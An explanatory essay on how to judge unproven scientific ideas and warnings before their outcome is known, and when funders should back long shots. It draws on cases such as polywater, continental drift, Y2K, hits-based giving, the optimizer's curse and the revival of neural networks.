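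Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider later offered Simon a second bet, that 15 trends, including carbon dioxide levels, global temperature and air pollution in Asia, would get worse between 1994 and 2004. Simon refused because he thought the trends were too far removed from human welfare. Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* (2026), written by a friend of Ehrlich after Ehrlich died that March, argues that the second offer shows he was right on the larger question. Clean air and a stable climate have no market price, so nobody profits from preserving them the way people profit from finding more copper. This is a good argument about pollution, but it doesn't defend the forecast about food, which people do buy and sell.

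### How Ehrlich defended the book

According to Legal Planet, Ehrlich admitted that in 1980 he had not known enough economics to see how markets could drive down metal prices. He conceded less about *The Population Bomb*. In a 2009 article, he and his wife Anne, who had helped write the book, said that its scenarios were stories to help people think about the future and that critics had mistaken them for predictions. They agreed that the scenarios were far off, especially in their timing, but thought the book's worst flaw might be that it was too optimistic. They also considered it a success because it had drawn attention to population and the environment.

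Ehrlich's forecast of mass starvation is in the prologue, where he stated it as a fact about what "will" happen. The defence of the scenarios is fair, but it applies only to the imaginary histories of the future in one chapter. Ehrlich warned readers that none of those would come true as written.

It is also hard to defend the forecast on the grounds that the book helped to prevent the famines by alerting people to the danger. Ehrlich had written that hundreds of millions would starve "in spite of any crash programs", so the forecast was wrong even if a programme prevented the famines. India was already importing large amounts of the new wheat seed in 1966, two years before the book came out, so the book can't have prompted those imports.

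False alarms can also do harm. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, recalls that Ehrlich wanted the United States to press India to sterilise men who had several children, and to send helicopters and surgical instruments. In 1976 and 1977 the Indian government sterilised about eight million people, many of them under pressure. Ehrlich's book was at most a small part of the reason, but the episode shows what people may be willing to do when they are certain catastrophe is coming.

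### When nothing happens

The year 2000 computer problem is the standard example of a warning that is hard to judge. Many programs stored years as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and on 1 January 2000 very little went wrong.

When people act on a warning and no disaster follows, that outcome alone tells us little about whether the threat was real. In an invented example, a warning has a 20 per cent chance of being right. A real threat would cause a disaster nine times out of ten if nobody acted, but only one time in ten if people took precautions. If no disaster comes, the chance that the threat was real drops to about 2 per cent if nobody acted, but only to about 18 per cent if people took precautions.

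Places that prepared less provide better evidence. Italy started late and spent little on the year 2000 problem, yet had few failures, which suggests that some of the spending elsewhere was unnecessary. The comparison is imperfect because Italy also benefited from software that foreign companies had already repaired. Faults in systems that nobody had repaired properly show that the threat was at least partly real. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women after the new year, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome.

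The evidence that prevention worked is much stronger for ozone. Scientists had measured chlorine destroying ozone before the controls took effect, so they didn't have to infer the danger from later events. They could also check whether CFC levels fell first and ozone recovered slowly afterwards, as they expected if the controls worked. Rowland (1996), in *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion by Chlorofluorocarbons (Nobel Lecture)*, reported that some CFCs had already peaked because of the restrictions, and expected large losses over Antarctica to continue until the middle of the 21st century. The hole still forms every spring, but it has begun to shrink. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues simulated a world without CFC restrictions, in which two-thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065.

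## Which signs separated sound ideas from unsound ones at the time?

In 1975, nobody could yet confirm that Molina and Rowland were right about ozone or that Ehrlich was wrong about famine. People had to judge the claims by signs such as who was making them, how they answered critics and whether anyone else had found the same thing. A sign helps only if it is visible early and appears more often with sound ideas than with unsound ones. Many of the items on well-known lists of signs fail this test.

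### Symptoms of a mistaken experiment

The chemist Irving Langmuir, a Nobel laureate, collected cases in which honest scientists had fooled themselves. Langmuir (1968), in *Pathological Science*, the transcript of a talk from 1953, lists six symptoms:

1. The largest effect comes from a barely detectable cause, and a stronger cause hardly changes it.
2. The effect stays close to the limit of detection, or shows up only after many measurements because its statistical significance is very low.
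3. Supporters claim great accuracy.
4. They offer fantastic theories that contradict experience.
5. They meet criticism with excuses thought up on the spur of the moment.
6. The ratio of supporters to critics rises to somewhere near 50 per cent, then falls gradually to oblivion.

Langmuir had seen several of these signs in 1929 at Columbia University, where Bergen Davis and a colleague named Barnes were counting faint flashes on a screen. They believed that alpha particles captured electrons only at certain voltages, exact to a hundredth of a volt. Langmuir secretly had the assistant change the voltage and found that Barnes's counts did not depend on it. Barnes immediately blamed gas in the tube. N-rays fit the list too. Blondlot thought that bricks could store the rays, but ten bricks had no more effect than one.

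Two of Irving Langmuir's symptoms of pathological science, the second (an effect near the limit of detection) and the third (claims of great accuracy), also describe LIGO, which measured a change in length far smaller than the width of a proton. Most geologists in 1930 would have said that continental drift had the fourth, a fantastic theory contrary to experience. The sixth, support that rises and then falls away, is useless at the time, because nobody watching support fall can tell whether it will recover, as support for drift did. The first, an effect whose size barely depends on the strength of its cause, is more helpful, because a real cause usually has a larger effect when it is stronger, and a critic can check this.

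Rousseau, who compared polywater with his own sweat, later condensed the six symptoms into two. He also added one he thought more important, which is that the researchers cannot bring themselves to do the experiment that would settle the matter.

### Who is making the claim?

Other lists concern how far an idea is from mainstream science. Gradowski measures this partly by counting how many of seven norms a theory breaks. The norms require a theory to be:

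1. supported by evidence that scientists in the field accept
2. consistent with established theories, facts and natural laws
3. understood in terms of a mechanism, at least potentially
4. coherent, internally consistent and based on reason
5. parsimonious, without needless new kinds of entity
6. grounded in controlled experiments
7. proposed by someone with relevant training.

In the 1920s, continental drift broke at least three of these norms, because Wegener was a meteorologist, the forces he suggested were far too weak, and nobody could test the theory with a controlled experiment. Polywater broke fewer, because it came from experiments in a leading laboratory. A funder who counted broken norms would therefore have preferred polywater. This is consistent with Gradowski's view, since she intends the count to show how fringe a theory is, not whether it is false.

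She also finds that nearly all the successful fringe theories she has studied came from people outside the field or outside institutions altogether. That leaves out the outsiders who failed, and there are a lot of them. In 2014 an online database of dissident scientists listed 2,290 people, according to Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo (2017), in *Demarcating Fringe Science for Policy*. They offer six marks of the fringe, meant to help officials decide what to ignore without having to judge who is right:

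- The claim is past its sell-by date, meaning that scientists once debated it but have lost interest, even if nobody thoroughly refuted it.
- Its supporters show "pathological individualism", prizing lone brilliance and rejecting any collective authority.
- They are primarily oppositional, united mainly by what they are against.
- They have revolutionary intent, and want to change how science works, for example by ranking old books above observation.
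- The work is counterfeit or violates scientific norms, like research that tobacco companies bought to create doubt.
- It has an oblique orientation, aiming at the public instead of other scientists.

These marks would quickly identify a society whose members share little except a dislike of relativity, but they do not help with harder cases. Collins and his co-authors count Weber's mistaken claims as science because he wanted to preserve as much existing physics as possible. N-rays and polywater showed few if any of the marks while scientists were still debating whether they existed. The sell-by date would have counted against continental drift in 1940 and the bacterial theory of ulcers in 1970, both of which were true.

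Gordin (2017), in *The problem with pseudoscience*, explains why sound and unsound ideas can be hard to tell apart at the time. Relativity and cold fusion both began as radical claims that scientists debated in professional journals, and only the outcome made one textbook science and the other a fringe belief. Asking whether a claim could be proved false doesn't separate sound ideas from unsound ones either. Gordin notes that many fringe doctrines, including theories about Bigfoot, make precise predictions that could fail.

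### New facts or only repairs?

The philosopher Imre Lakatos judged theories by how they change. In *The Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1978), he describes a research programme as a core of ideas that its supporters will not give up, surrounded by assumptions they adjust when something goes wrong. The programme is progressive if the adjustments predict new facts and some of the predictions come true. It is degenerating if they only explain away known facts.

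One sign was whether an adjustment that could look convenient also led to a new result that outsiders could confirm. The cloud reactions Solomon proposed implied high levels of chlorine monoxide inside the ozone hole, which NASA then found. Supporters of cold fusion added an unknown process to explain the missing neutrons, but it led to no such result.

It is hard to know how long to wait. Continental drift had few new successes between 1930 and 1955, so it would have looked stagnant just before it revived. Lakatos accepted that a degenerating programme can recover and that people may reasonably stay with it if they admit its poor record, though he thought foundations should refuse money to people who don't admit it. Feyerabend objected that nobody can use a standard without a time limit to decide when to stop.

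### Judging a lone warner

Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism official, and R. P. Eddy studied experts whose correct warnings people had ignored. Their 2017 book *Warnings* proposes a "Cassandra Coefficient" with 24 factors, which users score as high, medium, low or absent, according to a blog post by IBM. The factors fall under four headings:

- The warning: whether a response is available, whether such a thing has happened before, whether a mistaken consensus opposes the warning, whether the scale is overwhelming, whether it sounds outlandish, and whether people are overlooking something obvious.
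- The decision-makers: diffuse responsibility, attachment to an existing agenda, a problem too complex for them, ideological dislike of the remedy, cowardice, settling for half-measures, and failure to notice the unusual.
- The warner: proven technical expertise, an off-putting personality, reliance on data, original thinking, a questioning habit, a sense of personal responsibility, and high anxiety.
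- The critics: scientific reticence, a personal or professional stake, rejection by non-experts, and the argument that now is not the time.

Most of these signs help explain why people ignore a warning, but they don't show whether it is right. In The Penn Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, Clarke says some of the strongest reasons for ignoring a warning are ideology, existing agendas, and the problem's size and novelty. A false warning of a huge and unprecedented disaster would meet the same resistance. A reader of the article added that someone who forecast a slump in every major city would be right about a few.

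Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018), by a professional investor, applies the factors to the correct warnings that Bernard Madoff's investment fund was a fraud. The person who gave the warnings scored high, but the warnings and the critics scored low, so the reviewer would have given the case fairly low priority. The reviewer also tried the factors on several other warnings and got only a "maybe".

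Clarke's most useful suggestion is that people with sound warnings give their data to other experts and ask them to prove it wrong. He said this to an audience at MIT, according to MIT News.

### What people could see at the time

The table compares ten ideas at dates when their outcomes were still open. Drift appears at two dates. The ideas in the first five rows turned out to be right. "Implied" means that some result would clearly have counted against the idea, though its supporters may never have promised to give it up.

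| Idea and date | New predictions confirmed | Effect grows with better instruments | Critics can run the test | Supporters name a result that would change their minds | Allies outside the group | Mechanism consistent with known science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift, 1930 | A few: closer rock matches | Not yet | Hardly | No | Yes | Doubtful |
| Drift, 1965 | Yes: separate pole paths | Yes | Yes, with survey data | Implied: lopsided stripes | Yes | Possible |
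| Ulcer bacterium, 1985 | Yes: it inflamed a healthy stomach | Yes: better stains and cultures | Yes | Implied: relapse after cure | Yes | Unclear |
| CFCs and ozone, 1984 | Yes: chlorine monoxide | No: estimates had fallen | Yes | Implied: no chlorine monoxide | Yes | Yes |
| LIGO, 2010 | Yes: orbiting stars lost energy | Not yet | Hardly: too expensive | Implied: years of silence from Advanced LIGO | Yes | Yes |
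| N-rays, early 1904 | Apparently, by eye | No | Yes | No | Yes | Unknown |
| Polywater, 1969 | None clear | No | Yes | Implied: impurities | Yes | No |
| Weber's waves, 1973 | Apparently: a peak towards the galaxy's centre | No | Yes | No | Few | Not at that strength |
| Cold fusion, late 1989 | No: too few neutrons | No | Partly: no full recipe | No | Some | No |
| Facilitated communication, 1992 | None clear | Does not apply | Yes | No | Yes | Plausible |
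| Mass famine, 1971 | Too early | Does not apply | Only by waiting | Implied: a dated death toll | Yes | Yes |

Both sound and unsound ideas almost always had allies outside the group, so outside support hardly distinguishes them. Critics could test most of the unsound ideas at least as easily as the sound ones. People abandon a mistaken idea sooner when it is easy to test, but being easy to test does not make an idea more likely to be true.

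Some of the signs that people notice first also fail to separate sound ideas from unsound ones. Scientists ridiculed both continental drift and cold fusion. Wegener was an outsider to geology, and Pons and Fleischmann were chemists making a claim about nuclear physics. Blondlot and Weber, however, were experienced physicists working in their own subject. Critics called Marshall a zealot and said Wegener was advocating a cause, but Ehrlich was just as passionate.

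A missing mechanism is also a weak sign, because continental drift and birds' magnetic sense are both real but lacked a convincing one for decades. A conflict between the claimed effect and observation is more serious. Polywater conflicted with the existence of ordinary oceans, and Weber's gravitational waves conflicted with the survival of the galaxy. Jeffreys's calculation against Wegener showed no such conflict, because it ruled out particular forces, not the movement of continents.

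### How much is each sign worth?

The likelihood ratios below are rough judgements, since nobody has measured them.

A confirmed new prediction is the strongest sign in the table. Its ratio might be about 10 if outsiders confirmed the prediction with a method that leaves little room for interpretation, and if no rival theory gave any reason to expect the result. Otherwise the ratio may be nearer 2, because N-rays and Weber's waves also seemed to have successes.

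An effect that becomes clearer as instruments improve might have a likelihood ratio of about 5, meaning that it is five times as likely if the idea is sound as if it is unsound. Failure to find an effect counts against an idea only if the instruments should have detected something. The first generation of LIGO's detectors were expected to find nothing even if gravitational waves existed, so their null result had a ratio of almost exactly 1. When bar detectors more sensitive than Weber's failed to find the signals he had reported, the ratio was perhaps one-tenth.

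Naming a result that would change their minds perhaps only doubles the odds that the supporters' idea is sound, because they risk little until the result arrives. Refusing a cheap, fair test is worse than never having thought of one, and might cut the odds to a fifth of what they were. A conflict between the claimed effect and a solid observation might cut them to a tenth, while a missing mechanism might lower them only slightly. Support from outsiders adds almost nothing unless they checked the work themselves.

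Even passing a blind test is limited evidence, as one of Langmuir's cases shows. Fred Allison, a physicist in Alabama, claimed to identify chemicals from tiny delays in the way a magnetic field affected light, and used the method to announce new elements that were not there. Colleagues once gave him twenty or thirty secretly labelled solutions, and he reportedly identified them all. Langmuir could not explain it. Perhaps information leaked. If some such fault lets a false effect pass one blind test in fifty, then passing a single test can raise the odds that an effect is real by at most a factor of 50, however unlikely the result was by luck.

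These figures are only suggestive, because they come from a table of famous cases. Better instruments did not strengthen any of the four unsound ideas to which that sign applies. But if 40 per cent of all unsound ideas had the sign, four picked at random would still all lack it about 13 per cent of the time (0.6⁴). These four also weren't picked at random. They are famous partly because they collapsed so clearly, and an unsound idea that had a few lucky successes before fading away is less likely to be included.

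### Signs chosen with hindsight

A more basic objection is that anyone who knows how the cases ended can find signs that fit them. Suppose someone tries 100 meaningless signs on ten ideas, and a coin toss decides whether each idea shows each sign. The chance that at least one sign sorts nine or more of the ten ideas correctly is about two in three. Hindsight also affects how people fill in the cells. Du Toit's rock matches look like a confirmed prediction now, but a critic in 1930 could have called them more evidence of the same kind. Gradowski likewise warns that people call successful theories "promising" in retrospect, and that a theory needs someone to think it promising before it can succeed.

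The objection is weaker against signs proposed before the cases happened. Langmuir's list predates polywater, Weber's waves and cold fusion, and it describes all three fairly well. This is only a partial defence, because the list also fits some sound work, and people looking for new examples of pathological science tend to pick failures that match it.

It also helps if someone else chose the cases. The sociologist Allan Mazur took 31 public warnings about the health risks of technology, made between 1948 and 1971, from a 1977 book by Edward Lawless and checked them against later knowledge. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, 18 were valid and 13 were not. The amount of hype made no difference, but warnings that came from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions were true more than twice as often as those from officials or campaigners. Since 58 per cent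 of all the warnings were true, the odds of being true were probably at least three times as high for warnings from scientific sources as for the others. This is one of the few likelihood ratios here based on data.

Mazur looked for patterns after deciding which warnings were true, so his result needs testing on new cases. His list also contains only warnings that became public controversies. According to a review in *Choice*, quoted by the bookseller Booktopia, no comparable study covers warnings that nobody hyped or heeded but that later proved true.

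The answer can depend entirely on which cases are chosen. PJ Media's *Past Alarmism and the Future of Manmade Global Warming* (2011), a column sceptical of climate warnings, cites a study by Green and Armstrong in which all 26 past alarms turned out to be false or led to remedies worse than the problem. By contrast, more than half of the alarms on Mazur's list were true.

The best answer to the hindsight objection would be to score ideas before anyone knows how they will turn out. A funder could score every proposal, including those it rejects, on the table's six signs and compare the scores with the outcomes years later.

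## When should a funder back an idea that is probably wrong?

Most neglected ideas will still be more likely wrong than right, however carefully a funder scores them. In the earlier example, an idea from a class where 1 per cent are true needed two strong, independent signs to reach even odds. A funder who insisted on even odds would reject almost every early-stage idea, including the few whose success could make up for all the failures. A long shot is a good bet if success would be valuable enough. But the funder has to estimate that value, and the ideas that look best tend to be those whose value someone has overestimated.

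### Hits-based giving

Holden Karnofsky argued for funding long shots in *Hits-based giving*, a 2016 post for Open Philanthropy, the foundation he co-founded. He suspected that much of the best philanthropy fails, and he was willing to fund work that was more than 90 per cent likely to fail, because a few enormous successes would make up for the failures. For example, the Rockefeller Foundation paid for early research on the high-yielding crops that Ehrlich underestimated, and Katharine McCormick paid almost alone for early work on the contraceptive pill.

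Karnofsky argued that rules which make sense elsewhere would exclude such bets. Strong evidence is expensive, so it mostly exists for ideas that other people have already funded, and expert opinion tends to favour ideas that are no longer neglected. He therefore required neither strong evidence nor expert support. He also did not put extremely high weight on avoiding intellectual "bubbles". He shared a house with friends from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and thought he would miss some of his best opportunities if he refused their advice.

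A foundation misled by a circle of committed friends would give much the same explanation. Karnofsky accepted that outsiders would often think his foundation overconfident and underinformed, and that they might be right. His precautions were to disclose personal connections, look for the best counter-arguments and be open about uncertainty. These protect well against arrogance, but less well against the sincere, well-informed denial that Bénabou describes.

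Karnofsky's historical examples also leave out the failures. He admits this in a footnote, but replies that each of these philanthropists would have been on a fairly short list of prominent funders in their field. That limits how many funders he could have picked from, but we would still need to know how many projects each of them funded and how many similar projects failed.

### What the foundation has reported

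Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025, after giving away more than $4 billion. An updated version of Karnofsky's post, Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, describes three bets that paid off:

- From 2017 it funded David Baker's laboratory in Seattle, which wanted to design proteins with machine learning. The laboratory's tools are now standard in the field.
- It was the first major funder of the "Yes In My Backyard" (YIMBY) movement, which campaigns for more housing and has since helped to change the law in California and New York.
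- It paid for campaigns that persuaded more than 2,700 companies to promise to stop using eggs from caged hens.

The foundation also lists disappointments. Its work on genetically altering mosquitoes to stop malaria has not yet saved any lives, and Congress never authorised most of the pandemic funding that its grantees campaigned for.

The hits are real achievements, but it is hard to say how much the foundation contributed to them. The foundation suggests that the new tools helped Baker win a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, but the Nobel committee gave particular weight to a protein he had designed in 2003, long before the grant. Some of the foundation's most measurable successes weren't long shots. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger begins his list of its biggest wins with more than 100,000 lives saved by health programmes that already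 had strong evidence behind them. Berger writes in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that he once expected the best grants to be either very safe or very risky, but now thinks good ones exist at every level of risk.

To judge the strategy, we would need to know how many bets failed for each one that succeeded. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Wildeford (2016) proposed a study to find out and offered $1,500 to anyone who would carry it out. In its accounts, the foundation names successes and failures but does not give a success rate.

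Even an honest count of successes and failures would take a long time to become informative. If each bet has a 2 per cent chance of success, a funder who makes 50 independent bets has a 36 per cent chance of seeing no success at all (0.98⁵⁰). It takes about 114 bets to have a 90 per cent chance of at least one. A funder who can afford only ten such bets will probably see them all fail, and may prefer to join a larger fund. A funder with bad judgement can also use this arithmetic to excuse a long run of failures.

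Scoring forecasts about smaller events is one way to check a funder's judgement sooner. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, examined 743 forecasts by the foundation's staff, mostly about matters such as whether a grantee would hire someone by a given date. Their average Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, was 0.217. Zero is perfect, and always answering 50 per cent would have scored 0.25. Events that the staff thought at least 90 per cent likely happened only slightly more than half the time, though there were just eight of these. Forecasts averaging 6 per cent came true 12 per cent of the time, so the staff did not exaggerate small chances. But the staff usually scored their own forecasts, and someone who can predict hiring dates may still be bad at predicting breakthroughs.

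### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a funder evaluates three projects that are all worth zero. The estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of 1. If the funder picks the project with the highest estimate, that estimate will average 0.85, and the funder will be disappointed by that much on average. James Smith and Robert Winkler used this example in the 2006 paper that named the problem the optimizer's curse (quoted on the forum page *Optimizer’s curse*). The problem arises even when the estimates are unbiased, because choosing the highest one favors estimates that are too high. *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* notes that with 30 options, the average disappointment is about twice the standard deviation of the estimates.

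The problem shrinks when one project really is better than the others, but more slowly than the original paper suggested. *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reported that a faulty simulation had made the original figures for disappointment too small. If the true values of the three projects are one standard deviation apart, the funder picks the best one 73 per cent of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54 rather than the 0.22 first published.

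The optimizer's curse is worse for a funder who compares long shots with well-studied projects, because the roughest estimates can be too high by the largest amounts. The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), simulated 30 charities whose true effects came from the same distribution. Half of them, the speculative ones, had estimation errors four times as large as the rest. A funder who chose the highest estimate picked a speculative charity 93 per cent of the time, usually wrongly. Ignoring the speculative charities would have saved nearly twice as many lives.

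### Correcting the estimate

Websites that rank products face a simpler version of this problem. Karnofsky described BeerAdvocate's solution in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), five years before his defence of long shots. The site added ten imaginary reviews to each beer, all giving the average score of 3.66, which kept the ratings of beers with few reviews close to that average. Three real reviews of 5 stars then produced a rating of only 3.97, while 200 reviews averaging 4.75 produced 4.70.

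A funder can do the same with estimates of value. The prior describes what similar projects are worth, with mean μ and standard deviation σₚ. The estimate for this project is *V*, and its error has standard deviation σₑ. If both the prior and the error follow a normal distribution, the bell curve, then

corrected value = μ + (*V* − μ) / (1 + σₑ²/σₚ²).

Suppose the true values of similar projects average 1, with a standard deviation of 2, and a group estimates its own project's value at 100, with an error of 50. The error is 25 times the standard deviation, so the funder should count only 1/626 of the difference between 100 and 1. The corrected value is 1 + 99/626, or about 1.2, so the estimate should barely change what the funder expected before seeing it.

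In titotal's simulation, the formula multiplied the well-studied estimates by 0.8 and the speculative ones by 0.2. A funder who used the corrected figures chose the right kind of charity about three-quarters of the time. But the simulation gave the speculative charities no better chance of a huge success than the others. Supporters of long shots believe the true values of their projects vary far more than those of well-studied ones. If they varied four times as much, the formula would multiply the speculative estimates by 0.8 as well.

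The correction is hard to apply because nobody observes the true values or the errors directly. According to titotal, GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky also co-founded, does not explicitly correct for the curse and relies mostly on close scrutiny of each charity. But it does discount some weak evidence heavily. For example, it multiplies the estimated benefit of deworming children by 0.13 because the estimate depends almost entirely on follow-ups of a single experiment.

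### Claims of enormous stakes

Karnofsky used the formula to argue that a wilder claim can deserve less weight than a modest one. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims that a project is worth *X*, with an error as large as *X*. The corrected value is *X*/(*X*² + 1), so a claim of 1 is worth 0.5, a claim of 10 about 0.1, and a claim of 100 about 0.01. This gives the funder an answer to "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands money by threatening harm so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify paying.

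A commenter on *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions* cites a 2012 paper by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu with a similar message. If some measurements are much less reliable than others, an extreme result may mostly be a sign that its measurement is unreliable.

But this answer depends on the normal prior, under which huge successes practically never happen. In the example with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, a project truly worth 100 would be almost 50 standard deviations above the mean. The record of philanthropy and science suggests that very large successes are rare, but not that rare. A prior that allows for them has heavier tails than a bell curve, meaning that extreme values are more likely.

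Suppose 99 per cent of projects follow the same normal prior as before, but 1 per cent are hits worth 100. An estimate of 100 with an error of 50 is about seven times as likely for a hit as for an ordinary project, so the chance that this project is a hit rises from 1 per cent to nearly 7 per cent. Its corrected value is then about 8 instead of 1.2.

Now suppose the group claims 10,000, with an error of 5,000. If one project in 10,000 is really worth that much, the corrected value is again about 8, because the greater rarity cancels out the greater stakes. If one in 1,000 is, the corrected value is about 74, and if one in a million is, it is about 1.1. A funder may have enough past cases to guess how often projects are worth 100, but hardly anyone has enough to tell whether one in 1,000 or one in a million is worth 10,000. For claims of enormous stakes, the corrected value therefore depends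 mostly on a guess about how rare such projects are, and multiplying the claimed stakes by a small probability hides that guess.

The errors can also have heavy tails. A single wrong assumption in a long multiplication can make an estimate a thousand times too high, and titotal points out that such errors make the curse worse. *Too Much Good News is Bad News* (2024) explains that when heavy-tailed influences add up to an extreme result, one large cause is usually responsible. So if a group produces an astonishing estimate, the funder should first check the assumption that contributes most to it.

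### What a cheap test buys

A funder can pay to test an idea before deciding whether to pay for its full development. Suppose an idea has a 2 per cent chance of paying 2,000 and costs 100 to develop. Developing it without a test loses the funder 60 on average, because the expected return is 0.02 × 2,000, or 40. Now suppose a preliminary test costs 2, and 90 per cent of true ideas pass it but only 10 per cent of false ones do.

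Of 1,000 such ideas, 20 are true and 980 are false. The test is passed by 18 of the true ideas and 98 of the false ones. The funder spends 2,000 on tests and 11,600 on developing the 116 ideas that passed, and receives 36,000 from the 18 true ones. The net gain is 22,400, or about 22 per idea tested. Testing has turned a bad bet into a good one, even though 84 per cent of the ideas that pass are false.

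Nearly all the gain comes from money the funder does not spend on false ideas, so the funder would still come out slightly ahead even if the test rejected two-thirds of the true ones. But if more than about a third of the false ideas passed, the funder would lose money. Staging also fails if the funder keeps paying after a bad result, which is tempting once staff have become friendly with the group and recommended it to their superiors.

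Some of Coefficient Giving's hits began as small grants. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student side project that became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which trains people for AI safety research. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff, while recent cohorts have had around 100 fellows. This growth showed that the programme could attract and train people, which was a good reason to give it more money, but a different test is needed to tell whether their research makes AI safer.

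Other ideas cannot be tested on a small budget. A cheap version of LIGO could not have detected a gravitational wave, but funders could check whether the instrument was improving by comparing its sensitivity with planned targets.

### When a test comes too early

An early review can also do harm if good ideas usually look unsuccessful at that point. *Incentives and Creativity*, a 2011 paper by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, compares two ways of funding American biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, chose people instead of projects, supported them for five years at a time and was lenient at the first review. Grants from the National Institutes of Health were typically shorter, paid for a specified project and were hard to renew without early results.

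The three economists compared 73 scientists whom the institute appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 others who had won prestigious early-career prizes. After adjusting for differences in their earlier records, they estimated that an appointment increased a scientist's output of papers by 39 per cent, and the number among the most-cited 1 per cent by 96 per cent. The institute's scientists also published 35 per cent more papers that were cited less than anything they had written before. We would expect more hits and more flops from people who were taking bigger risks.

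This is some of the best evidence on long-term grants, but it does not isolate the effect of grant length. The institute also gave its scientists more money and prestige, and its selectors may have spotted promise that publication records don't show. All these scientists had already done excellent work, so the results are weak evidence of how a group with no such record would use five years of freedom.

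A funder can give long grants and still use cheap tests if the tests can detect a false idea early without also rejecting most true ones. A blind test of a letterboard method can do that in an afternoon, but counting a young biologist's publications after two years probably can't.

### Why a community should spread its effort

A bet that is poor for one funder may still be good for the field if everyone else is working on the most likely idea. The philosopher Philip Kitcher analysed this in a 1990 paper, *The Division of Cognitive Labor*. To illustrate his argument with invented numbers, suppose ten scientists are working on a problem, and exactly one of two approaches will work. Approach A has a 60 per cent chance of being the right one, and approach B has a 40 per cent chance. Each scientist using the right approach has a 20 per cent chance of finding the solution, independently of the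 others.

If all ten scientists choose A because it is more likely to work, the field has a 54 per cent chance of success. If four of them work on B instead, which they can do without believing in it, the chance rises to 68 per cent. This is because a tenth scientist adds very little to A, while the first on B explores a possibility that nobody was covering.

More surprisingly, Kitcher argued that ambition can produce a sensible division of scientists without anyone planning it. If all ten work on A, each has about a 5 per cent chance of getting the credit, while someone who moved to B would have an 8 per cent chance. Scientists who care only about credit will keep moving until seven are on A and three on B, which gives the field a 67 per cent chance of success, almost as good as the best arrangement. This works only if people on B can get paid, and they can't if every funder separately backs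 the likelier approach.

In computer models from 2007 and 2010, the philosopher Kevin Zollman studied how long such diversity lasts. The simulated scientists repeatedly choose between two methods, using whichever seems better from their own results and those of their contacts. When everyone sees everyone else's results, the group agrees sooner but is more likely to agree on the worse method. A few unlucky early results can lead everyone to drop the better method, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. Groups with fewer connections, or with more stubborn members, keep using both methods for longer.

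Zollman used Palmer's 1954 study of stomach bacteria as an example of a misleading result that spread too widely, though there were few researchers for it to mislead. In 2017 Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor also found that limiting communication helps in the model only when the problem is hard, for instance because the two methods are almost equally good or the data are scarce. The effect is too fragile to justify keeping scientists apart, but the model does suggest that a few people with an irrational attachment to an unpopular idea can be useful to a field, even when their confidence is no evidence that they are right.

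### Neural networks

The neural network is a good recent example of a long shot that succeeded. It is a program that learns from data by adjusting the connections between many simple units. Frank Rosenblatt built an early version, the perceptron, in the late 1950s. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved that networks with a single layer of adjustable connections have severe limits.

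The simplest example is a unit that should switch on when exactly one of two inputs is on. The unit multiplies the inputs by weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, adds the results, and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold *t*. To stay off when both inputs are off, it needs *t* ≥ 0. To switch on for either input alone, it needs *w*₁ > *t* and *w*₂ > *t*. But then *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*t* ≥ *t*, so it also switches on when both inputs are on, and no amount of training can fix this.

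A network with another layer can solve the problem. Minsky and Papert knew this, but nobody then had a good way to train such networks, and they reported an "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". That judgment turned out to be wrong, although the proof that single-layer perceptrons can't solve the problem was correct. A funder in 1969 had good reason to stop paying for single-layer perceptrons, but much less reason to give up on neural networks altogether.

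Most money for AI went to programs that followed explicit rules, though a few researchers, such as Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan, kept developing neural networks. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which can train networks with several layers by working out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusting it accordingly. By the late 1990s, banks were using Yann LeCun's networks to read cheques. But other methods did as well or better on many of the small datasets of the time and were easier to analyse, so neural networks went out of fashion again.

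In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) started a programme on neural computation led by Hinton, who had moved to Toronto in 1987 with its support. LeCun and Yoshua Bengio joined the programme, which was small and paid largely for researchers to meet and work together. In 2006 Hinton and two colleagues published a way to train deep networks one layer at a time, which revived interest in them. Within a few years his students used deep networks to improve speech recognition.

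The breakthrough came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a contest to identify the objects in photographs. Each program could make five guesses per picture. Theirs missed with all five guesses on 15.3 per cent of the pictures, while the next best entry did so on 26.2 per cent. Most of the field switched to neural networks within a few years. Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield, but mainly for work from the 1980s, so the prize is little evidence about CIFAR's decision in 2004.

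### Did CIFAR have good reasons or good luck?

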